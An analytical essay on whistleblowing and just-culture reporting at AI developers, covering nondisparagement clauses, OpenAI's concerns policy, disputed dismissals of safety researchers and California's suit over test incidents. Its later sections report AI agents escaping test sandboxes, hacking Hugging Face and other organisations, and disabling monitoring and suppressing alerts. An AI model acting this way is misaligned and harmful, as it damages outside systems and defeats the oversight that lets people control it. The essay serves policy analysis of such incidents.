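In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

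Sayidali and colleagues open their case for the Senate bill with Kokotajlo, but the bill probably would not have protected him. He wanted to be free to warn the public, and the bill protects disclosures only to public authorities, members of Congress and certain people inside the company. He also risked his equity by refusing to sign an agreement, not by making a report. Under the bill, no contract could waive a person's right to report to Congress, but a company could apparently still pay departing staff not to criticise it in a newspaper. SB 53 also forbids developers to make contracts that stop risk staff from reporting to the authorities or to the right people at work, but it does not cover what staff tell the press.

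Google DeepMind's contracts at its London office forbid staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, according to NDTV's summary of a Washington Post investigation. The contracts came into dispute in the autumn of 2026. After Sofia Liguori, a former employee, told the BBC that she had ignored her terms to speak against Google building military AI, staff checked their own, and dozens then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform.

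On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. A spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the part of the clause that applies after employment from its terms for new hires. Current staff still want that part removed from existing contracts, with good reason. A message on an internal platform is easier to reverse than a signed contract, and a former employee would have to trust it for decades, through changes of management and perhaps after saying something that seriously embarrassed the company. The new terms also appear to keep the ban on criticism during employment.

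The clause may have little legal force against a genuine safety disclosure. The Employment Rights Act voids any agreement that would prevent a worker from making a disclosure it protects. But the Act sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer or a regulator, and general criticism of a company's military work may not qualify for protection. An employee quoted by NDTV suspected that an unenforceable clause could only be there to intimidate people. Whatever Google intended, someone who has read their contract but not the Act could easily conclude that they must keep quiet.

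Non-disparagement clauses matter more to a reporter who later loses their job and wants to explain why than to the engineer in variant A, who only wants to tell a manager about an honest mistake. If the employer describes the dismissal as discipline for misconduct and the clause bars the former employee from contradicting it, the remaining staff hear only the employer's account.

### What the companies' own policies contain

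OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed public text on reporting from an AI developer. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI defines good faith as "a reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The policy does not protect knowingly false or misleading reports. Staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first, but OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct. An appendix for EU countries recognises the limited cases where European law protects public disclosure.

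OpenAI staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024. According to the policy, the company cannot use metadata to identify an anonymous reporter, and its compliance team can send questions through the system without learning who the person is. This allows the team to follow up, which is often difficult with anonymous reports, though a detailed account may still reveal who wrote it.

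OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". The reporter normally hears back within 30 days. In some types of cases, including retaliation complaints, the company may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

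A safety concern follows a looser process, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The compliance team asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can pass the matter to senior leaders or a committee of the board. This suits a disagreement about whether a model is ready for release, where nobody may have done anything wrong, but is less suited to a report that someone skipped a check, because somebody has to find out what happened.

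The main policy has no appeal procedure for the reporter or the person accused, and no provision for people who report their own mistakes. It also leaves discipline partly to a manager, who may have helped cause the event. The company checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns the case, but it is not clear whether that check covers this manager.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed any violation of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI as something to report. The corresponding category in the 2026 text covers only intentional violations of company policy, alongside breaches of law. This brings the policy closer to just culture, since an accidental breach no longer counts as misconduct under that heading, but it may also mean that a colleague's repeated carelessness goes through the looser process for safety concerns. The change is incomplete, because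 the general definition of misconduct still includes any violation of OpenAI policy and the security category does not require intent, so a manager could file the same wrong network setting as an innocent safety problem or as security misconduct.

Anthropic has published less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that in November 2025 the company had no public whistleblower policy but planned to share more. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page mentioned three main channels for staff to raise safety concerns, with confidentiality protections. By December the company had published part of its policy, covering reports that it had not followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public safety framework.

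In the published part, Anthropic treats internal reports of such breaches as legally protected. AIWI wanted to know the legal basis for this. California's SB 53 may provide one, because it makes a developer's published framework binding.

Outsiders know even less about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. AIWI describes OpenAI as an exception in an industry that has not published its whistleblowing policies. The EU's code asks signatories to make their policies readily available to workers and suggests a public website as one way to do this, so a company can comply by posting its policy where only staff can read it. That may be enough for current employees, but it means job applicants and regulators can't compare employers. An applicant can't find out whether Meta or xAI allows appeals, or how either treats someone who reports their own mistake.

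Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports companies' answers to a questionnaire. It records four answers on whether a company's policy protects people who report in good faith without being certain, and all four are yes. The questionnaire also asked about concerns about conduct that violates no specific policy and about pressure to compromise safety standards. Companies had an obvious reason to answer favourably, and their answers don't show how managers would treat someone who reports.

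AIWI distinguishes between publishing a policy and publishing evidence that it works, and nearly all the public material is policy. Anthropic has promised to check its compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". AIWI thought this promising but had no details of what the company measures. OpenAI's policy includes target times for handling reports but no figures on how often the company meets them. It also does not disclose how many people have used the Integrity Line or whether any of them later lost their jobs.

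Staff may not be able to enforce these policies either. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates a legal right only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim it. American technology companies commonly employ people "at will", which means the company can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. A dismissed employee would then have to show that a statute covered the report.

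AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk. The figure alone can't establish that, because if 95 per cent of whistleblowers first report inside the company and everyone faces the same risk, about 95 per cent of retaliation cases will involve internal reports. It does show that a law or code protecting only reports to the authorities would leave out most of the people who suffer retaliation.

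### Variants A, B and E in a California company

If the engineer in the network-restriction case worked in California for a large developer whose policy had the same wording as OpenAI's, the engineer could rely on both state law and the company's policy.

In variant A, the engineer makes a first slip and tells a supervisor. California law protects the report if the engineer reasonably believes it discloses a breach of the developer's published framework. If the framework contains no firm commitment to isolate models during tests, the engineer probably has no claim, however honest the report. Even with a claim, the engineer could receive the same warning the developer gives for slips it finds in its logs.

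The company's policy should protect this engineer, but its wording leaves some doubt. The setting is already correct, so the safety concern may need no further attention, and the slip was unintentional, so it may not count as misconduct under the safety heading. A sympathetic compliance officer would cite the general definition of misconduct, which covers any breach of policy, and the instruction that staff who are unsure should report anyway. But protection for the most ordinary kind of near-miss report shouldn't depend on the officer's sympathy. Adding one sentence stating that the policy protects people who report their own mistakes would remove the doubt.

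The engineer in variant B has reported three similar slips. California law protects each report on the same terms, with no limit on how many times a person can rely on either statute. But neither statute stops the developer from treating the three reports together as proof of poor work.

The policy makes that easier, because OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employer must be able to tell an engineer that their work is poor. But if the manager knows of the slips only from the engineer's own reports, the manager can punish candour without intending to retaliate. The EU code's mention of negative evaluations would help prevent this if it also covered reports to managers. A company could achieve the same effect by barring managers from using self-reported slips in performance reviews, while still letting them offer training.

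In variant E, the deliberate skip clearly fits the policy's definition of misconduct, and the colleague who took part has first-hand reason to believe it happened. California law does not exclude people who took part, so a colleague who reports a breach of the framework has the same protection as an innocent witness. A colleague whose job includes managing risk could also use the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires and receive monthly updates.

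Neither regime offers the colleague a lighter sanction for coming forward. Under the policy, the investigator would examine both the colleague's and the engineer's parts, and a manager would help decide on discipline for both. The colleague therefore has good reason to report anonymously and leave out their own role, which would give the safety team an incomplete account of how two people got round the check. The anonymous line could help if the company gave participants proof that they had reported, like NASA's returned strip, and reduced the sanction for anyone who had described their own part before investigators identified them.

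## Dismissals at OpenAI tested against standards of fair treatment

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they broke clear rules on sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext for punishing people who had raised safety concerns or worked with outside researchers. Too little is public to settle who is right. Wang's case matters most for self-reporting, because it involves a mistake she says she reported herself.

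### The work that came before the leak inquiry

In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, on AI models that write out their reasoning as they work. People can read these steps, called a chain of thought, to check what a model is planning. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, the three say they raised concerns inside OpenAI about designs that would make models harder to understand or control.

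Balesni and Korbak were also in contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the new designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in a company chat channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

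Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident and had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He had complained internally that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Wang's main concern was the speed of AI development. In July she and more than a thousand other AI company staff signed a public letter calling for a slowdown.

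On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI announced internally that it was investigating a leak. Its security team called in several people, including the three, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt denies having given The Information anything confidential.

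A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Korbak says it objected to the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. Wang says it accused her of accessing an executive's email. All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

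### What each side has said since

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. In its first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. According to Associated Press (2026), the letter added that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They asked OpenAI to keep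 its promise to let outside evaluators in, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, in which the company's research leaders also say the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Later in the month, OpenAI told the Journal that it had never approved Signal, but using the app was not the only reason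 for the dismissals.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that the members asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Their letter describes "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI fired for sharing information with a safety group. Neither side would accept that description, because OpenAI says the dismissals involved more than sharing information and the researchers say they shared nothing confidential.

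The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer. Individual members cannot compel an answer by letter, but committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

### Jasmine Wang and the executive's inbox

Wang says she once needed access to an executive's inbox for her work. Nearly a year before her dismissal, she asked the company to remove that access, but it did not. In September, she says, she mistakenly opened a sensitive email addressed to the executive, reported this immediately and did not share the contents with anyone. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for *repeatedly* accessing the executive's email. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company did not have a problem with the access itself.

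If Wang's account is complete, no just-culture scheme would support dismissing her. Opening the wrong message is a slip, and the company had left in place the access that made it possible. Her claim about the access is plausible. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about overly broad access to internal documents. Those warnings did not concern email, so they show only that the company had trouble restricting access elsewhere.

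Wang describes opening the executive's mail by mistake once, but the reason she says she was given includes the word "repeatedly", which could change the assessment. Some of the openings may date from when she still needed the inbox for her job, and several later ones could also have been accidents. If someone with both inboxes in one program opened 40 messages a day and clicked on the wrong inbox once in 5,000 times, that person would accidentally open nearly two of the executive's messages over 220 working days. But if Wang was deliberately reading the executive's mail after asking to lose access, that would be a knowing violation, and she could hardly have thought it justified. OpenAI's mail logs may show when the messages were opened, but they would not show whether she meant to open them.

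OpenAI's later comment makes the case harder to understand. If the access was not the problem, the company must have objected either to what Wang did with it or to something unrelated to the inbox. She denies passing anything on. If the company objected to something unrelated, the reason it gave her was incomplete at best. In Christopher Cain's railway case, the employer's changing reasons helped persuade the court that the employer had retaliated. But a manager can explain a sound decision badly in a short meeting, so a written statement of reasons would have helped OpenAI as well as Wang.

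How much credit Wang deserves also depends on how OpenAI found out about the openings, because the case for leniency is strongest when someone comes forward before anyone suspects them. Her report may have made no difference if investigators had already found the openings, but if it prompted someone to check the logs, an honest report started the process that led to her dismissal. Both the mistaken opening and the leak inquiry date from September, but nobody has said publicly which came first.

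Under American retaliation law, it would matter little that she reported her own mistake. If a statute protected her report, a court would ask whether OpenAI also dismisses people who open such emails and don't report it. The company's main reporting policy has no clause for people who report their own mistakes.

### Whether Korbak and Balesni knowingly broke a rule

OpenAI had good reason to investigate. A model's internal design is among an AI company's most valuable secrets. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October, it told its employees not to share model architectures with them because the risk of leaks was too high. That month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in a conference room meant for the company's leaders.

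The two men could have broken a rule by what they told Greenblatt or how they told him. If one of them knowingly sent details of an unreleased design without permission, this would be a possible reckless violation under Reason's tree, and Marx would ask whether the researcher knew the risk was serious and unjustifiable. A sincere belief that outsiders needed to know would count in his favour, but it would not entitle him to decide alone which secrets to reveal.

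Using an unapproved app to send material the company had cleared is much less serious. Marx would probably call it at-risk behaviour and have a manager coach the person. Korbak cannot easily argue that the approved channel was unworkable, since he was also using Slack. But applying the substitution test would mean checking whether other researchers in his position also used Signal. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations, so it has people to compare him with.

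Investigators looking for a leak will naturally be suspicious of a setting that automatically deletes messages. Korbak replies that people throughout Silicon Valley treat the setting as a "basic security best practice". The deleted messages can't prove a leak or clear the two researchers. It would be more informative to know when each of them turned the setting on. If it had been on for months, it was probably a habit, but turning it on after the inquiry began would look like concealment.

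Phone checks also put people who have done nothing wrong at risk. An employee's phone may contain messages to a regulator or lawyer, so a search for one leaker can expose someone else's confidential report. Nobody has said publicly how OpenAI limited what its security officers could look at.

### A fair sanction, an honest mistake or a pretext

The dismissals could have been unfair without being retaliation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly hoping for a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Posner's reasoning in the Koziara case would protect an employer that made such a mistake if it honestly believed the accusation.

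Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is*, a podcast transcript from December, argues that the reasons OpenAI gave for the dismissals were probably pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, although the three meetings took place at the same time. The differences are poor evidence, since people who did different things should receive different explanations. Holding the meetings at the same time also stops the first person dismissed from warning the others. More troubling, OpenAI has not publicly tied any of its stated reasons to the leak that started the inquiry. Investigators may properly act on unrelated misconduct they find, but a manager who wants to get rid of a critic could use a broad inquiry to look for it.

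OpenAI's public explanations have become broader but do not contradict one another. The company first cited mishandled information, then added a further breach of trust and repeated violations, and later cited a "pattern of misconduct". A court could test BNSF's conflicting explanations in Cain's case, but OpenAI's are too general to test that way.

The fact that all three were outspoken about safety is only limited evidence of retaliation. The inquiry focused on people who talked to Greenblatt, mostly safety researchers, so it would have caught safety advocates whatever OpenAI's motive. This focus also weakens OpenAI's case if the company never looked at how staff in other departments talked to outsiders, the same gap as in BNSF's evidence against Koziara.

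Koziara at least had the charges against him heard by managers who were not involved in the events, and an arbitration board reviewed the result. No public account describes a comparable hearing at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak says that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him and that a guard then walked him out. He had argued internally for giving METR more access. The decision would look much worse if someone who had opposed him on this helped decide his case.

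OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish its evidence, but it does not explain why the three would have received nothing in writing. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. A private letter naming the documents, dates and rules would let them answer the charge without making anything public.

The table lists the main facts that are still missing. The first five would help decide culpability, and the last two whether the stated reasons were pretexts.

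| Missing fact | Helps OpenAI's case if | Helps the researchers' case if |
|---|---|---|
| What Korbak and Balesni told Greenblatt | It included confidential design details | It included only cleared material |
| Rules on outside contacts at the time | They clearly barred Signal, and staff knew this | They were unclear, or managers used Signal too |
| When the messages began to delete themselves | After the inquiry started | Long before it |
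| How Wang came to open the executive's email | She opened messages deliberately after she stopped needing access | She clicked on one by mistake |
| How OpenAI learned of this | Investigators had already found it | It learned only from her report |
| What happened to others who did the same | They also lost their jobs, whatever their views | They received a warning or nothing |
| Who made the decisions | People with no stake in the safety disputes | People whom the three had challenged |

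Even proof of a pretext might not win a lawsuit. California's AI law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people at work, but METR and Redwood fall into neither group. The researchers' internal warnings are a better basis for a claim, though only if those warnings met the law's conditions.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the police. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, then sent board members a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

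Aschenbrenner says the personnel department gave him a formal warning for taking the memo to the board. In spring 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said at the time that it was unclear what information they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, according to NDTV. He says he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, although it had already published a similar timeline. He also says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo, according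 to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation".

If Aschenbrenner is right about what OpenAI told him, the company counted a report to its own board as a first offence, then dismissed him for a second event that would otherwise have led to a warning. Such a rule discourages reporting even more than counting honestly reported slips does, because the first "offence" was the report itself. In court, his evidence would meet even the narrower definition of a contributing factor and defeat the company's claim that it would have dismissed him anyway. He would still need a statute that protected the memo, and the court would have to believe his account of the conversation over OpenAI's denial.

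Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive material before sharing a document with outside safety researchers. Aschenbrenner's earlier dismissal may have given staff some notice that OpenAI could treat such sharing as leaking, which weakens the argument that Korbak and Balesni were only following the norms of the time. Balesni's claim that he obtained permission first is therefore important.

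The cases differ most in how much OpenAI explained. Aschenbrenner could identify the line that the company called sensitive and argue that it was already public. The three researchers say OpenAI gave them nothing that specific to dispute. The blogger thezvi, who follows AI companies closely, speculates that Aschenbrenner's 2024 case affected the later one because giving an explicit reason had made OpenAI look worse. If so, employers learn from such disputes to say less, and any requirement to give written reasons would have to come from a law or a contract.

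### What a list of dismissed critics can prove

Another critic, besides these four, left OpenAI in disputed circumstances in January 2026, when the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had criticised a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. The allegation doesn't involve secrets or outside researchers, so her case adds little to the others except another dismissed critic.

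A list like this will grow even at a company that never retaliates. Suppose 30 people in a department of 90 criticise their employer in a year, and the employer dismisses six of the 90 for reasons unrelated to their views. On average, two of the six will be critics. Journalists will probably write about those two and not the other four. To detect retaliation, an outsider would have to compare how often critics and other employees lose their jobs after similar conduct.

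Wang counts 1,386 signatories to the July letter on slowing AI development, including herself, and guesses that they make up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading AI companies. If the signatories at OpenAI have since lost their jobs no more often than similar colleagues, the company is unlikely to be punishing that opinion in general. Korbak once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so. Neither similar rates of job loss nor Korbak's post would clear the company in the three cases, because a manager can tolerate public criticism and still retaliate against someone who obstructs a particular project.

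One proven case would show that OpenAI's safeguards can fail, but not how often they do. Public disputes also cannot show how many honest mistakes the company has forgiven, since neither the company nor the employee has much reason to publicise them.

### Fear among the staff who remain

Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. Wang worries that staff will be too frightened to tell evaluators "what's really going on". These claims are plausible but second-hand, and they come from one side of the dispute. In early October thezvi observed that no one still at OpenAI had commented. Fear could explain their silence, but so could loyalty or ordinary caution about discussing a colleague's dismissal.

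The secrecy may frighten people more than the dismissals themselves. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed someone for sending out a confidential design, other staff would know not to do that. Since they don't know what the three did wrong, cautious employees may avoid everything the three are known to have done, including criticising new designs and helping METR. They may also decide not to report a misdirected click. This would happen even if OpenAI's private evidence was conclusive.

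Counting reports before and after October would be as ambiguous here as in aviation, so evaluators would do better to compare what staff tell them with the logs. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards, which gives staff some approved people to talk to. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the evaluators cannot access the company's Slack and can speak only to certain employees. All three former researchers see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access.

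One of its terms could make staff more guarded. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This prevents Apollo from publishing unverified remarks, but to get confirmation it presumably has to tell OpenAI what an employee said, and in a small team a manager may be able to guess who said it.

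OpenAI tried to reassure its staff in its 9 October statement, promising to "continue to be extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". It may well have a good record of doing so, and could publish how many people reported their own mistakes in a year and how many of them it disciplined. It has not defined a good-faith mistake, set a time limit for reporting one or named who decides whether a mistake qualifies. Under the FAA's waiver, a pilot can check most of the conditions before filing a report. An OpenAI engineer who opens the wrong email has only Wang's story to go by, and may decide not to report the mistake unless the company explains how her conduct differed from a good-faith one.

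## When the company is both the reporter and the repeat offender

In October 2026 OpenAI promised to forgive its staff's good-faith mistakes. On 16 November California sued the company over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and over other occasions when OpenAI's agents had escaped from tests. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the attack, published the results and strengthened its safeguards. California is in a similar position to the manager in variant B, whose engineer reports every mistake but keeps making them, except that California also disputes how candid OpenAI has been.

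A company can disclose only what it knows, and it learns much of that from its staff. If it expects to be sued over whatever it discloses, it has a reason to discourage staff from reporting incidents internally.

### Who found the July incidents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI describes what followed in its technical report. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face said it had already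 replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced its agents' part in the attack on 21 July.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. OpenAI's own account is that its alert came first, and that it then learned from talking to Hugging Face that both companies were investigating the same event. In both versions, OpenAI's investigation began about six days after the attack ended.

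Warning signs had appeared as early as late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In June, responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alert, they found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and they shut it down. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Monitoring tools and an observant team had produced these warnings without anyone having to confess to anything. Protecting reporters would have done little good here unless someone with authority to stop the tests had also understood the reports.

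Investigators would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI even if the company had kept quiet. Hugging Face had already found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers and the outside account that the agents used to store files. When detection is that likely, the incentive models support reducing the penalty only slightly for a company that comes forward.

Anthropic's incidents might have stayed hidden much longer without OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the announcement prompted the company to begin searching the records of its own tests on 23 July. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published,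 and neither had noticed the break-ins.

The cause resembled the wrong network setting in the engineer's case. After a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, the test machines had internet access, although Anthropic had told the models they had none. Neither company knew, so nobody could have reported the mistake. Leniency for reports would have helped only if it had also given Anthropic a reason to search its records.

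Anthropic wrote that, in line with a "blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to plan repairs with a partner, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic owes the organisations its models broke into. Anthropic was also judging itself when it called the events closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, though it said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

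KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published before Anthropic's disclosure, pointed out that silence from companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not mean they had nothing to report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta had also acknowledged by late August that its models had hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI's disclosure therefore helped uncover at least one other company's incidents, and a penalty based only on OpenAI's own conduct would give it no credit for that.

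### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI's foundation and its public benefit corporation under two general laws. He alleges that the company breached the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tests models, and that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations.

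Bonta describes the July attack as one of at least 80 incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, this figure counts the times OpenAI allegedly admitted losing control of its agents during tests, not successful attacks. The state says OpenAI had made only 27 of them public, or about a third if both figures count the same kind of event. OpenAI replied that it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). That might explain why it didn't disclose some incidents, but OpenAI alone judged their severity.

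The total of 80 is weak evidence of recklessness by itself. After July, OpenAI searched the records of millions of model runs, and a company that searches that hard will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. A regulator who based penalties on the total would penalize companies for searching.

It would be more telling if the same kind of failure had recurred after OpenAI tried to fix it. That arguably happened in July, when agents got out the day after tests resumed, though OpenAI can answer that they used a different, previously unknown flaw. California also points to 20 September, when an agent allegedly left its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The state says the company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing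 an escape but was still slow to stop one.

Bonta bases part of his case on OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cites the company's admission in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. He argues that both contradict OpenAI's safety assurances.

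Other developers' lawyers will notice that the state would have had less to quote if the company had kept such findings to itself. But if publishing a finding brought immunity, a company could make false assurances for years and then escape the consequences by admitting the truth in one blog post. As a compromise, a report-use protection for companies would bar the state from quoting a company's incident report against it, but the state could still try to prove a false assurance from internal messages or other records.

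The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. According to The Vanguard USA, the state complains that the company answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies obstructing the inquiry and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the state appears to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

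California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's testing and make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts may count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but the orders on testing and profits are probably the larger threat. Daniel Ho, a law professor whom Myrow interviewed, says the case could also produce a fuller account of events through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. That may not happen if the parties settle.

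After OpenAI's announcement, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in August, and Myrow reports that 15 other states have told the company to preserve its records. But the attack was already public and involved hundreds of agents, so OpenAI could hardly have avoided an investigation by saying less. California therefore does not seem to be punishing OpenAI for being open. If Pusateri is right that the state has singled out his company, then it has so far been milder with Anthropic, which disclosed intrusions that its victims had missed. A policy of rewarding early disclosure would produce roughly the same result, whether or not anyone intended it here.

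### How a company's liability reaches its staff

Bonta accuses OpenAI of *knowingly* developing models without adequate safeguards. Internal reports are some of the best evidence of what a company knew. If an engineer writes in June that a test network is open and a model escapes through it in July, the engineer's message helps prove the state's case. The company would be easier to defend if the engineer had never written the message, though it would be no safer.

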